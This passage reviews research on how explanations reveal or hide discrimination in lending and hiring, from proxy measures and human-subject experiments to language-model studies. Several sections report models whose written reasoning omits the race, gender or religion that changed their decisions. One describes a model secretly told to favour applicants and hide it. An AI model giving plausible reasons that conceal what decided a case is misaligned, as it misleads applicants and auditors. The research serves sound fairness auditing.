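To establish that a lender discriminates through a proxy, an examiner needs to know how strongly an input indicates group membership. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (Sharma, 2026) proposes measuring this by the input's most revealing value rather than its overall correlation with the group. Suppose an input is 1 for a few members of a group and 0 for everyone else. The correlation may be weak, but anyone with a 1 must belong to the group, and a complex model can single those people out.

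Sharma compares how common the value is inside and outside the group. Living in D is eight times as common among minority applicants as among the others (80% against 10%), so knowing that an applicant lives there multiplies the odds that they belong to the minority by eight. Using this factor makes the test equally strict for small and large groups. If a value counted as a proxy only when at least 95% of the people with it belonged to the group, the factor would have to be at least 19 for a group that makes up half of all applicants, but about 614 for a group that makes up 3%.

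Sharma leaves the choice of threshold to the organisation. District D counts as a proxy with a threshold of 5 but not with a threshold of 10. Sharma works for Upstart, a company in the lending business, and Bordt and colleagues would presumably want somebody else to set the threshold. Lenders usually have to estimate applicants' race, which makes a real proxy look weaker, so Sharma recommends lowering the threshold to compensate.

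An input can reveal race and still be useful for another reason. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) describes a way to test whether a model uses such an input as a substitute for race. The examiner adds the protected attribute to the model and checks whether the effect of the suspicious input changes. For the lender, she could add race to the formula and refit it to the repayment records. If the penalty for D shrinks from 3 points to almost nothing and race accounts for the difference, the formula was using the district as a substitute for race. If the penalty stays at 3, living in D predicts missed payments even among people of the same race. The new formula is only for this test, and nobody has to use it for decisions.

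The SHAP tutorial tries this in its simulation with two offsetting errors. When it adds sex to the model, the whole gap previously attributed to the brand X purchase score shifts to sex, while the gap attributed to job history does not change. This correctly identifies the purchase score as a proxy for sex and the job histories as faulty in themselves.

Passing this test would not clear the lender. The penalty would also stay at 3 if the lender had recorded late payments more strictly in D than elsewhere. Even if the records were accurate, the lender would have to justify the rule.

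Researchers could test by experiment whether explanations help expose discrimination through a proxy. Begley, Mougan, Sharma and their colleagues all worked with simulated or public data. A more demanding study would take models as complex as those lenders use, plant proxies in some of them, and compare three kinds of evidence: individual explanations, pooled explanations combined with each person's group membership, and results alone. It would count how many planted proxies each kind of evidence revealed and how often it led to a false alarm. If pooled explanations did no better than results alone, regulators would have little reason to demand them.

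## Whether people notice discrimination when shown an explanation

An auditor with thousands of explanations and a record of each applicant's race can find a proxy such as district D. Most people who read explanations have neither. They include loan officers deciding whether to follow the software's advice and applicants trying to understand a refusal.

Experiments with such readers measure three outcomes that people often confuse. Suppose a loan officer learns that living in D counted against an applicant. She perceives unfairness if she thinks the software treats people unfairly. She detects it correctly if she suspects biased systems, or wrong recommendations, more often than sound ones. She acts on it if she overrides the software. An officer who distrusts all software will perceive unfairness but not detect it, because she suspects sound systems as often as biased ones. Another may spot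 a real bias and still follow the recommendation because she assumes the software is more accurate than she is.

### Loans and women's colleges

In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023) tested whether people notice a protected attribute more easily than a proxy. They asked 350 Americans to predict whether applicants for small loans would repay on time. The loans were real, but the researchers invented a gender and a university for each applicant. They arranged the data so that women repaid less often than men, and made some of the universities women's colleges, which made university a proxy for gender.

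For each applicant, participants saw a prediction from a model that used either gender or university. The model predicted that two in five women and three in five men would repay. Some participants also saw a feature attribution, a chart with a bar for each input pointing towards "complete" or "late".

After participants had judged ten applicants, the researchers asked them how fair the system was. They then told everyone that the model had approved women only about 65% as often as men, which fails the 80% rule of thumb in US discrimination law. Some of those who had seen universities also got a chart showing how strongly each university was associated with women. The others learned only that systems can discriminate through proxies. Everyone then judged ten more applicants.

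The table shows how each kind of information affected participants' view of the model and the balance between women and men in their own predictions:

| Information added | Model that used gender | Model that used university |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | Seemed less fair; predictions less equal | Seemed as fair as before; predictions less equal |
| Bias disclosed, no explanation | No clear change | No clear change |
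| Bias and colleges' link to gender disclosed, no explanation | Not tested | Seemed less fair; predictions no more equal |
| Bias disclosed, with explanation | No clear change | Seemed less fair; predictions more equal |
| Bias and colleges' link to gender disclosed, with explanation | Not tested | Seemed less fair; predictions more equal |
| Explanation and disclosure, compared with neither | Seemed less fair; predictions no more equal | Seemed less fair; predictions no more equal |

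In the first row, people who saw that being a woman counted against applicants thought the model was less fair, yet they approved fewer women than people who saw no explanation. When the model used applicants' universities, people who saw the explanation also approved fewer women, but they didn't notice anything wrong. They seem to have taken the chart as a reason to agree with the model. One participant wrote that an applicant from a women's college "didn't go to a good college".

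Disclosure helped people who had explanations for the proxy model, but only enough to offset the harm the explanations had done. As the last row shows, people with both an explanation and a disclosure made no fairer predictions than people with neither. Some were unmoved even when told about the bias. One wrote that if the AI was discriminating, "it probably has a good reason to".

The experiment may understate how much people resisted the model, since the researchers counted "neutral" answers as agreement even though some participants chose them because they suspected bias. It may also overstate the benefit of disclosure. Nobody did the second round without a disclosure, and people who have just answered a question about fairness may pay more attention to it anyway. Because every model was biased, the experiment measured whether participants perceived bias and how they acted, but not whether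 they would have suspected a fair model just as often.

Explanations made people's predictions more accurate, but women repaid less often in the researchers' data, so anyone who followed the model's bias was more likely to be right.

Explanations may also continue to do harm after people stop seeing them. Goyal and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which explanations led people to make more unfair decisions, even after the researchers removed both the explanations and the model's predictions.

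### Professors and teachers

To measure whether people notice discrimination, researchers need cases in which they know whether the software is right. Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022), in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, used short online biographies of people whose occupations they knew. They asked 600 participants to decide whether each of 14 biographies belonged to a professor or a teacher, and paid them five pence for every correct answer.

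Software gave a recommendation each time, and six of the 14 were wrong. All six errors followed the stereotype, with three female professors labelled as teachers and three male teachers labelled as professors. A third of the participants saw no explanation. The others saw LIME explanations, which highlighted the words that had counted most. One group saw highlighted words about the job, such as "research", while the other saw words associated with gender, including obvious ones such as "husband" and less obvious ones such as "dance" and "engineering". The researchers had trained two models so that the explanations would be accurate, and picked biographies on which the models agreed. All participants therefore got the same biased recommendations.

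On a scale from 1 to 5, people who saw job-related words gave the system 3.53 for fairness, and people who saw gendered words gave it 2.54. Neither group became better at finding its mistakes:

| Explanation | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 59.5% |
| Job-related words | 56.9% |
| Gendered words | 58.0% |

The differences are small enough to be due to chance. Somebody who followed every recommendation would have scored 57.1%.

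Gendered words made participants 4.5 percentage points more likely to override the software than job-related words did, according to Gallaga's *When Should Humans Override AI?*, a summary from the University of Texas. But these participants rejected good recommendations about as readily as bad ones. They tended to call women professors and men teachers, whatever the person's real job.

This still made the results more equal. Without explanations, participants mistook 41.3% of female professors for teachers, compared with 21.9% of male professors. Showing gendered words halved this gap, from 19.3 points to 9.7, partly because participants misjudged more of the men. Showing job-related words widened it. The gendered explanations prompted people to push against a stereotype, which happened to offset the software's error. An employer who looked only at the gap would wrongly conclude that these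 explanations help people correct discrimination. If somebody had already corrected the software, the same reaction would probably have created a new bias against men.

Participants who thought the system least fair overrode 52% of its recommendations, and those who thought it fairest overrode 31%. This doesn't prove that thinking the system unfair made people override it more, because participants rated it after the task and may have judged it by how often they had disagreed with it.

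The task was also hard. Half of the biographies belonged to professors, so guessing would have been right half the time, and participants did little better. Someone who can't tell a professor from a teacher is unlikely to recognise a wrong recommendation, whatever the explanation. This is a limitation of the experiment, but recruiters often have the same difficulty predicting which applicant will do well.

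The two experiments seem to conflict, since explanations that mentioned gender made predictions less equal in the loan task but more equal in the biography task. The other contents of the explanations may account for the difference. In the loan task, gender appeared beside sensible inputs such as the size of the loan and the applicant's occupation, which may have made the whole prediction look reasonable. In the biography task, the highlighted words had almost nothing to do with the job, which may have discredited the recommendation. If this is right, people can most easily dismiss a protected attribute when the model uses little else, which is true of few real models.

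### Hiring with a biased assistant

A more recent experiment, *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), shows how strongly biased advice can influence people who get no explanation. Participants screened CVs for 16 occupations, from housekeeper to nurse practitioner. They had four minutes to read five CVs and choose three candidates for interview. Two candidates were white, two were equally qualified men from one other racial group, and one was clearly unqualified. The CVs indicated race through names and affiliations, such as being president of an Asian student union. The analysis covered 528 people and 1,526 of these choices.

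The simulated software marked each candidate with a green tick or a red cross. When it gave no advice, or recommended one candidate from each of the two main groups, participants chose white and non-white candidates at similar rates. When it recommended only white candidates for a high-status job, participants chose mostly white candidates 90% of the time. When it recommended only non-white candidates, they chose mostly non-white candidates slightly more often than that. For low-status jobs, the figure was about 85%.

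Less extreme bias had the same effect. The researchers measured how strongly three real language models favoured white candidates, and made the software's recommendations match those rates. For high-status jobs, about 74% of the recommendations favoured white candidates, as did 75% of participants' choices.

The four main candidates were equally good, so a participant in a hurry lost nothing by using the ticks to choose between them. The 90% figure therefore doesn't show that people would pass over a better candidate on the software's advice. But many real applicants are about equally good too, and a tie-breaker that always favours the same race is discrimination.

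People who called the software's recommendations poor were only a little less influenced by them. Among this group, advice in favour of non-white candidates for high-status jobs still reduced the chance of choosing mostly white candidates by about 45 percentage points. Wilson and colleagues found hints that taking a test of unconscious racial associations before the screening made choices about 13 points less stereotypical, although no individual comparison was statistically clear.

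An explanation would have added little in the most biased condition because the pattern was already visible on the screen, for example as ticks beside both white candidates and crosses beside both black ones. The researchers did not directly ask participants whether they had noticed it. Noticing may well matter, since an earlier study they cite, with German and Turkish candidates, found that people relied less on recommendations once they saw that the recommendations were biased. That fits the loan experiment, where people used explanations more fairly after being told about the bias.

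### People who lose their case

Loan officers and recruiters can override a recommendation, but applicants can only accept or challenge the decision. Explanations seem to make applicants more inclined to accept it.

Researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 British adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. One group learned how the AI worked, another how it had reached its recommendation, and a third got no explanation. ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a press release from November 2026, gives the results on seven-point scales. Confidence that the process was reliable rose from 2.82 without an explanation to 4.22 with one, and emotional trust rose from 2.72 to 3.60. Intention to appeal fell from 5.26 to 4.46 among those who knew how the AI worked, and to 4.33 among those who knew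 how it had reached its recommendation.

These effects are large, but the midpoint of the 1-to-7 scale is 4, so even people given an explanation were still inclined to appeal on average. The participants also hadn't lost a real case. In a real case, people might give up more easily because of legal fees or fight harder because they faced eviction.

The researchers attribute most of the gain in trust from explanations (61% to 72%) to a feeling of respect. A court shows respect by explaining itself, but it can do so with an explanation that contains nothing useful. Schoeffer and colleagues cite a 2019 experiment in which "placebic" explanations, which gave no information about the system, produced similar levels of trust to real ones.

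People's views also depend heavily on whether the result favours them. Christina Pfeuffer, a psychologist at the Catholic University of Eichstätt-Ingolstadt, reports an online experiment in which 929 people considered AI systems that allocated scarce resources, with varying results and levels of transparency. A favourable result was the strongest predictor of whether people found the system fair and trusted it. Satisfaction surveys are therefore a poor way to look for discrimination. Most of the invented lender's successful applicants would probably call it fair, including those who got their loans because they live outside D.

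In these results, as in the older ones, people's trust can rise or fall for reasons that have little to do with whether the decision was right.

### When acceptance is a benefit

An explanation that persuades people to drop hopeless appeals saves them money and months of worry, and lets courts spend more time on stronger cases. Losing to a process one can respect also has some value. But discouraging an appeal is dangerous for someone who lost because of discrimination, since an appeal may be her only remedy.

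Whether explanations do more good than harm therefore depends on who stops appealing. Suppose a court rules against 1,000 people, 100 of them wrongly. Without explanations, half of each group appeals. The court could then try a reassuring explanation, which makes everyone less likely to appeal, or an informative one, which helps people see whether they have a case:

| Explanation | Appeals by the 900 who lost rightly | Appeals by the 100 who lost wrongly | Total |
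|---|---|---|---|
| None | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| Reassuring | 360 | 40 | 400 |
| Informative | 320 | 80 | 400 |

A court that only counted appeals would see the same improvement in both cases. Yet with the informative explanation, 30 more wrongly judged people have a chance of redress than before, while with the reassuring one, 10 fewer do. The Dublin study's averages can't show which kind its participants received, because either kind could lower the average wish to appeal.

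Discrimination is also harder to find when fewer people appeal, because advisers can spot a pattern only if enough people complain. If each refused applicant receives a polite and plausible letter, advisers may take years to notice the pattern.

Institutions have a reason to prefer reassuring explanations, since appeals cost them money and embarrass them. They can also often choose among several accurate explanations, as Bordt and colleagues showed. A lender that tests which of its letters produces the fewest complaints could end up hiding its district rule without anyone intending to.

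### An experiment that would settle it

The Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026) reviewed the evidence from Britain and found no study of how AI-assisted processes in the justice system had affected the people whose cases they handled. Experiments with imagined rulings and paid volunteers are a reasonable start, but better ones are possible.

The experiment would use three kinds of system: one biased by a protected attribute, one biased by a proxy, and one that is fair. Participants would not know which they had. Some would receive no explanation, some a placebo, and others a feature attribution or a counterfactual. Another group would get the attribution plus figures on who is affected, such as the share of each racial group living in D. Goyal and colleagues also cite research in which showing people the outcomes of similar cases helped them notice unfair differences, so the experiment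 should include this kind of explanation too.

The researchers would measure the three outcomes separately. For perception, they could ask people how fair the system seems. For detection, they would subtract the share of people who suspect the fair system from the share who suspect a biased one. If 60% suspect the biased system and 55% suspect the fair one, the explanation has mostly made people suspicious of both. For action, they would compare how often loan officers override wrong and right recommendations, and how often applicants appeal wrong and right refusals. The applicants should have real money at stake and pay a small fee to appeal, so that the experiment measures behavior and not just intentions.

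A lender or benefits office could then repeat the test with real decisions by sending different letters to people chosen at random. Independent reviewers would have to check a random sample of the refusals, including those nobody appealed, because people wrongly reassured by an explanation will not complain.

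## Whether a language model's stated reasons show what decided the case

The people in those experiments had to interpret charts, ticks and highlighted words. A language model can instead explain a decision in ordinary sentences. An employer that uses one to screen CVs can ask for a short paragraph about each candidate. The result reads much like a recruiter's note, for example "good technical skills, but too little experience managing people."

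A language model writes its reasons as it writes any other text, by predicting one word after another, and nothing in this process ensures that they match what determined the decision. If these reasons were accurate, applicants could understand them without an expert, lenders could not pick a convenient comparison group, and an auditor could search a million decisions for the word "pregnant". Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, treat a hiring rationale as something they asked the model to write, not as a record of how it reached its answer. Researchers can test whether a model's text mentions the factors that changed its decisions without settling whether a machine can have reasons.

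### Matched applications

The test comes from research on human employers. Economists send out fictitious applications that differ only in the applicant's name, then count the replies. Keita and colleagues cite an American experiment with more than 83,000 applications, in which distinctively Black names lowered the reply rate by 2.1 percentage points.

Researchers can submit two versions of a CV, identical except for the applicant's name, to the same language model. If the model rejects one and accepts the other, no remark it makes about work history can explain the difference, because the work history was the same in both.

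A single pair of CVs that differ only in the name proves little, because many models give different answers when they receive the same text twice. Researchers therefore count the changed decisions across many such pairs. If names make no difference, about as many changes should favour one group as the other.

### Hiring with a company description

Earlier studies had found that a short instruction not to discriminate removed racial and gender gaps in simple tests. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, confirmed this and then made the task more like real hiring. They took 111 information technology CVs, gave them names that suggested a Black or white man or woman, and asked models whether to interview each candidate. Every prompt included one of four warnings against bias. In the more realistic versions, they added a company's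 name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page, or told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

These details produced gaps in interview rates of up to 12 percentage points, favouring Black over white candidates and women over men. The racial gap for Mistral Small 24B, an open model, rose from 2 points to 11. With Meta's company description, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had racial gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the phrases about diversity in Meta's text were responsible, but the gaps stayed about the same after they deleted those phrases.

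The gap disappeared when the models had to reason before answering, but it came back when the prompt also limited selection to the top 10% of candidates. Karvonen and Marks searched this reasoning for keywords and had GPT-4o read it as well. Neither method found any mention of race or gender. They then examined Claude 4 Sonnet in a setting where it chose Black candidates and women 10 to 11 percentage points more often. Its decision changed with the candidate's race or gender on 63 CVs, and its reasoning mentioned neither factor in any of these cases.

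Some of the 63 changes may have happened by chance, and in those cases the reasoning left nothing out. But chance changes roughly cancel out over many CVs, so they are unlikely to explain a 10-point gap. In at least some cases the name must have mattered, and the rejected candidate's file would have contained only an ordinary comment about skills or experience. A white man rejected this way could have a valid complaint, since discrimination law also protects men and majority groups.

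### Neutralising race and gender inside the model

Karvonen and Marks also looked for the source of the gaps inside the models. At each of its layers, a language model represents the text it has read as a long list of numbers, called an activation. One can think of an activation as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Concepts often correspond to directions in this space, so that moving a point one way makes the text more "female" as far as the model is concerned, and moving it the other way makes it more "male". The researchers found and neutralised the directions for race and gender in four steps:

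1. They ran the model on short invented scenarios about people of different races and genders, and averaged the activations for each group.
2. They subtracted one group's average from the other's, divided each number in the result by how much it normally varies, and scaled the whole list to length one. This gave the direction *u*.
3. They measured how far each group's average lies along *u* and took the midpoint, *b*.
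4. While the model read a real CV, they moved each activation *v* to that midpoint.

The formula for the last step is

$$v' = v - \bigl(\langle v, u\rangle - b\bigr)\,u$$

where ⟨*v*, *u*⟩ is how far *v* lies along *u*. Suppose the group averages lie at 1 and 5, so the midpoint is 3. An activation at 4.6 moves back by 1.6 and one at 1.2 moves forward by 1.8. Both end up at 3, and whatever they contain at right angles to *u* stays the same. The researchers did this for every word and at every layer.

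Afterwards the gaps were typically below 1 percentage point and always below 2.5. The models lost little of their general ability. On a standard knowledge test, two of them lost less than half a point, and two versions of Google's Gemma 3 lost 1.1 and 3.7 points.

The edit also worked when the CVs had no names. Models favoured candidates in alumni networks at Howard or Morehouse, two historically Black institutions, over those at Georgetown or Emory. The race direction came from scenarios unrelated to these colleges, yet neutralising it removed most of the gap. This is good evidence that the models had inferred race from the college rather than simply rating Howard a better university.

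This result is encouraging for people who want to find bias by looking inside the model, because it concerns systems far too complex to read. But matched applications had already revealed the gap before anyone looked inside. The edit also requires access to the model's activations, which an employer that rents a commercial model does not have. And somebody has to choose which directions to neutralise. Karvonen and Marks chose directions for two races and two genders, which would not help a candidate whom the model marks down for a disability.

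### Searching for unstated bias

Nobody can think of every factor that might sway a model, so *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) automates the search. The paper counts a factor as an "unverbalized bias" if changing it shifts the model's decisions in one direction by more than chance would explain, and if the model cites it in its reasoning for no more than 30% of the applications where the decision changed. "Bias" here means only a systematic shift, so a legitimate consideration can qualify.

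The search has four stages:

1. A program groups similar applications and picks 30 of them. A language model reads these, without seeing any decisions, and suggests factors that might matter.
2. For each factor, a language model writes instructions for producing two versions of an application, one with the factor and one without it or with its opposite. Another model checks whether the rewriting changes anything else. This check removed 42% of the suggested factors.
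3. The program discards any factor that the tested model already cites in more than 30% of its ordinary decisions.
4. The tested model judges the pairs, in batches that start at about 200 applications and keep doubling. The program drops a factor if the model turns out to cite it too often, or if it has almost no chance of reaching statistical significance.

In the loan task, for example, Claude Sonnet 4 judged two versions of 2,500 applications, which differed in the applicant's stated religion. It approved the versions with a minority religion 3.7 percentage points more often, a difference of about 92 loans. In one pair, the model's reasoning described the applicant's debts as a decisive problem in one version and the same debts as outweighed by good credit in the other. Either paragraph would look reasonable by itself. When the decision changed between versions, only 12.4% of the reasoning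 cited religion.

To check that such a difference is not chance, Arcuschin and colleagues use McNemar's test, which ignores every pair with the same decision in both versions. If *b* is the number of changes in one direction and *c* the number in the other, the test statistic is

$$\frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}$$

The published figures imply that roughly 350 decisions changed, for example 221 in favour of the minority religion and 129 against it. The statistic is then 92² / 350 ≈ 24. For a single test, a value above 3.84 is significant at the usual 5% level, but the researchers used a stricter threshold because they tested many factors.

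Many of the 129 changes in the other direction were probably due to chance, and chance probably produced a similar number in the favoured direction. The bias is clear only across all the cases, so even an applicant who could see both versions of her own file would not know whether her religion had changed the decision.

Arcuschin and colleagues tested seven models: Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast, QwQ-32B and two sizes of Gemma 3. They found unstated biases in all three tasks:

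| Task | Applications | Unstated biases |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring | 1,336 | In favour of women (five models), Black-sounding names (five) and Spanish speakers (one) |
| Loans | 2,500 | In favour of women (five models), ethnic minorities (two), a minority religion (one), good English (three) and formal writing (two) |
| University admissions | 1,500 | In favour of women (three models) and racial minorities (four) |

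Most of these effects were between 2 and 6 percentage points. A lender might defend a preference for good English by arguing that good English is a sign that the customer understands the contract, while a court might see the preference as indirect discrimination against immigrants. The search cannot settle which view is right, but it does show the lender that there is a preference to justify.

Grok's explanations were much more open than those of the other models. They mentioned one race-related factor in 67.5% of its ordinary decisions, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. Grok sometimes counted an applicant's background as a contribution to diversity in admissions, while in loan decisions it noted demographic details and called them irrelevant.

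Arcuschin and colleagues count a model's denial that a factor matters as citing that factor. If a model writes that heritage is irrelevant but heritage changes its decisions, the search will not report an unstated bias, even though the false denial is worse than not mentioning heritage. The search also misses cases where the reasoning cites a proxy, such as a hobby more common among men, without naming the group. So the table probably understates how often stated reasons mislead.

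The researchers checked their method by secretly instructing a model to favour certain applicants and hide it. The method caught 85% of these planted biases, but it can catch only factors suggested in its first stage, and it tests each factor separately.

### Equal mortgage decisions and a hidden signal of race

Some models treat matched applicants equally and still keep information about race that could change their decisions. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) tested Gemma 3 12B on 1,500 pairs of invented mortgage applications. The two applications in each pair had the same finances, but one had a name common among Black Americans and the other a name common among white Americans. The model approved 27.27% of the applications with white names and 27.13% of those with Black names. It approved only the white applicant in 12 pairs and only the Black applicant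 in 10.

Tripathy and Buckmann then compared the activations. The average difference between the two groups grew from almost nothing in the first layer to a distance of about 1,200 in the second-to-last, then fell to about 8 in the last. To find out whether this difference could affect decisions, they multiplied it by up to 40 and added it to the activations for 32 approved applicants with white names. In the middle layers, this turned almost all the approvals into refusals. Shifting the activations for approved applicants with Black names in the opposite direction had little effect. In another model, Qwen2.5 14B, decisions about applicants with Black names were easier to change than those about applicants with white names.

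The natural difference was only about 1% of the size of an activation, so multiplying it by 40 produced a much larger push than any real application would. As a control, the researchers tried differences between names from the same racial group, which changed far fewer decisions. But those differences were smaller to begin with, so the same multiplier gave a weaker push, and a control with pushes of equal size would be more convincing. The asymmetry is better evidence that race matters here, because if any large push could change the model's decisions, pushes in both directions should have done so.

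Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, found something similar in three small open models. They identified a direction for expertise inside each model by comparing sentences such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years" with sentences by beginners. They then had users mention their race, gender or income while asking professional questions. These details changed how expert the models represented the user to be, but race and gender had little effect on how complex the answers were. On a hiring task, pushing Llama 3 8B away from the expert end cut its hiring rate from 95% to 41%, so the direction does affect decisions. Complexity is a crude measure, though, and the answers may have differed in other ways.

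### Whether an inactive association is discrimination

If the invented lender added race to its formula with a weight of zero, no applicant would gain or lose a point because of it. Tripathy and Buckmann's mortgage model resembles this formula. Direct discrimination requires worse treatment, and the model treated the matched applicants almost identically, so it is hard to see whom it discriminated against.

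Prohibiting models that associate names with race would also be impractical, because any model trained on a wide range of text will have learned that some names are more common among Black Americans. Most loan officers know this too, and we don't accuse them of discrimination for knowing it, or even for being aware of a stereotype, if that knowledge never affects their decisions.

But a factor with a weight of zero in one test may affect decisions in another. Karvonen and Marks also tested Gemma 3 12B, which treated the races almost equally in their simple hiring test, but not after they added a company description. Neutralising the race direction then removed most of the gap, so information about race that had little effect in the simple test was affecting decisions in the more detailed one.

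An auditor who finds a hidden association in a model cannot tell from it which group will lose out, or whether anyone will. In the mortgage study, pushing Gemma towards Black names led to refusals, but in the hiring study the visible bias favoured Black candidates. These results do not contradict each other, because the tasks were different.

An inactive association therefore seems to be a risk of discrimination, not discrimination itself. A lender that knows about the association should test the model with the prompts it uses in practice, and test again whenever it changes them. If it doesn't, and a gap appears later, the lender will find it hard to claim that the gap was unforeseeable.

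### Whether asking for reasons reduces the bias

Requiring a model to explain its decisions might make them fairer, as it sometimes does with people. This is possible only if the model writes its reasons before it decides, since reasons written afterwards cannot change the decision.

The largest comparison is a study from Singapore, *Small Changes, Big Impact* (Tan, Khoo and colleagues, 2026). The researchers made 40 versions of each of 100 CVs. These had no names but included languages, activities, voluntary work and hobbies typical of different ethnic groups and genders. They tested 18 models with and without asking for a two- or three-sentence explanation before the answer. When models compared two CVs directly, the gap between the most and least successful groups rose from 6.5 to 7.2 percentage points with explanations. When models scored CVs one at a time, the gap in how often each group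 had a top-scoring CV rose from 6.3 to 7.2 points. Some models improved and others got worse, and the pattern was not statistically significant. Explanations therefore did not reliably help, but the study does not show that they do harm.

In *Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning*, Pearman, Osborne and colleagues (2026) gave language models questions that invite a gender stereotype but don't contain enough information to answer, so the correct response is to say so. Asking Llama 3 8B to think step by step raised its share of correct responses from 43% to 76% on one set of questions, but the same request lowered Qwen2.5 32B's share from 78% to 69% on another set. They also classified more than 27,000 passages of reasoning from five open models and found that the reasoning was about as coherent when it led to a biased answer as when it led to the correct one. A recruiter who checks whether the model's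 argument makes sense will therefore often miss the bias.

Asking a model for reasons can change its decisions in other ways. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo, 2026) reports that in 2024 experiments with GPT-4, Llama 2 and other models of that period, asking for reasons made the models 15% to 40% less likely to hire anybody, but did not consistently reduce the differences between men and women. An employer that tests a model without explanations and then switches them on is in effect using a different system from the one it tested.

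Training in reasoning does not seem to make models more open about their reasons. Arcuschin and colleagues compared QwQ-32B, which has had such training, with a closely related model that has not. Their search discarded factors that the models had cited, and the share discarded for this reason was almost the same for both, at 97.0% and 97.2%.

### Conflicting directions of bias

Most, but not all, of these studies found a bias in favour of women and minorities. Two other studies used very different material. In *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) tested 29 models on candidate profiles for 177 American occupations. In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026) converted 60 CVs into the standard Japanese format and gave them to five models.

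| Study | Decision | Who did better |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Whether to hire | Women by 13% and Black candidates by 8%; disabled candidates did 6% worse |
| Hoffstedde and colleagues | Score out of 10 | Women, by 0.16 points |
| Tan and colleagues | Comparison or score | Mostly Chinese and white men; Indian and Malay candidates did worst |
| Keita and colleagues | Estimated salary | Men, by 1% to 3% |
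| Gerszberg and colleagues | Whether to hire, and pay | Women in hiring; men in pay in most models |

Part of the disagreement comes from what the models are asked. The models that Gerszberg and colleagues tested were more likely to hire women and usually rated them as better qualified, but most of the models offered women less money. An employer could read a favorable assessment of a female candidate without knowing that the same model would have suggested a higher salary for a man.

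In the CVs, Keita and colleagues described men with phrases such as "technical lead" and women with phrases such as "people manager". In a smaller test that separated these descriptions from names and pronouns, the male descriptions raised every model's salary estimate, but male names and pronouns raised only some models' estimates.

Training seems to explain much of the preference for women and Black candidates. Wang and colleagues compared ten models before and after training them to follow instructions and human preferences. This training made the advantages of women and Black candidates about five times as large and more than doubled the disadvantage of disabled candidates. The training data the researchers could examine contained less material about the equal treatment of disabled people than of women or Black people. Human employers in earlier experiments gave Black candidates 32% fewer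 positive responses, so these models did not simply copy the prejudice in human hiring.

Telling a model to ignore gender does not guarantee that it will. Hoffstedde and colleagues told the models in Japanese to disregard the candidate's name and gender, but this made no meaningful difference. Removing the name eliminated almost all of the bias, although GPT-4o then refused to assess 42% of the CVs. In Singapore, removing names would not have been enough, because the models could identify a candidate's ethnic group almost perfectly from the remaining details, mainly languages.

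### How far the results apply to current models

The evidence that stated reasons hide bias comes mainly from models released in 2025 or earlier. Studies of more recent models have found much smaller gaps. In one experiment, Vohra and Ravikiran tested Kimi K3, Qwen3.5, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.1 Pro and found no reliable differences by race or gender. A small preference in ratings, too weak to pass their test, shrank further when they let two of the models reason first.

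In *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?*, Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues (2026) tested two newer models, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol, on 572 CVs from 11 occupations. Changing a candidate's gender, ethnicity or origin moved the average score by at most about a third of a point out of 100, and none of the differences was statistically significant.

But the models' scores varied so much between runs that a small bias could have gone undetected. Ul Haq and colleagues submitted the same CVs seven times and listed the five candidates with the best average scores for each job. In a typical run, GPT-6 Luna left about 30% of these candidates out of its top five, and GPT-6.1 Sol left out 18%. A candidate could miss an interview because of this variation, and a paragraph about her experience would not mention it either. The researchers also tested JEV, a system that returns probabilities and writes no text. It was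 easier to check for bias than the models that write text because its scores hardly varied between runs, and the researchers detected demographic effects of up to 0.37 points.

The problem may persist under conditions that the newer studies did not test. Vohra and Ravikiran used minimal prompts, and Ul Haq and colleagues made every model follow a fixed list of seven criteria. Karvonen and Marks also found almost no bias in simple tests, and found it only after adding a company description or an instruction to select only the top 10% of candidates. Neither of the newer studies tried this, and neither examined whether the models' reasons mentioned race or gender. The studies of activations used open models with at most 72 billion parameters, so their results may not hold for the commercial models that many employers use.

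### Testing stated reasons against known causes

To settle the question, researchers would need current models and cases where they know what affected the decision. They could train some copies of a model to slightly favour applicants with a known factor, such as a particular postcode or attendance at a women's college, without teaching the copies whether to mention it. They would leave other copies unchanged. All the copies would then judge matched applications in realistic conditions, with a job description, a company description and a limited number of places.

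Researchers should run each version of an application through the model many times. If a candidate gets an interview in 12 of 20 runs under one name and in 4 of 20 under another, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Researchers could then examine the reasons the model gave for that candidate, and not only the reasons it gave across all candidates.

Researchers would measure how often the stated reasons cite a planted factor, such as race, when it affected the decision, and how often they cite it when it did not. A model that mentions race in every explanation would do well on the first measure but would be useless to an auditor. Statements that race was "irrelevant" should be counted separately, because a reader who sees one will probably stop looking. If the reasons named the planted factor in 80% of the cases it affected and in 5% of the others, an auditor could use them to decide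 which files to investigate, but an applicant still could not rely on the reasons in her own letter. If the rates were 10% and 8%, an auditor would learn almost nothing about discrimination from the reasons.

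## Whether a legally sufficient explanation lets a person challenge discrimination

An applicant who cannot trust the reasons in her refusal letter may have a legal right to better ones. But laws that create such a right mostly regulate what an organisation must disclose. A lender can comply with them and still leave the applicant unable to show that it refused her because of her race.

### A phone contract for €10 a month

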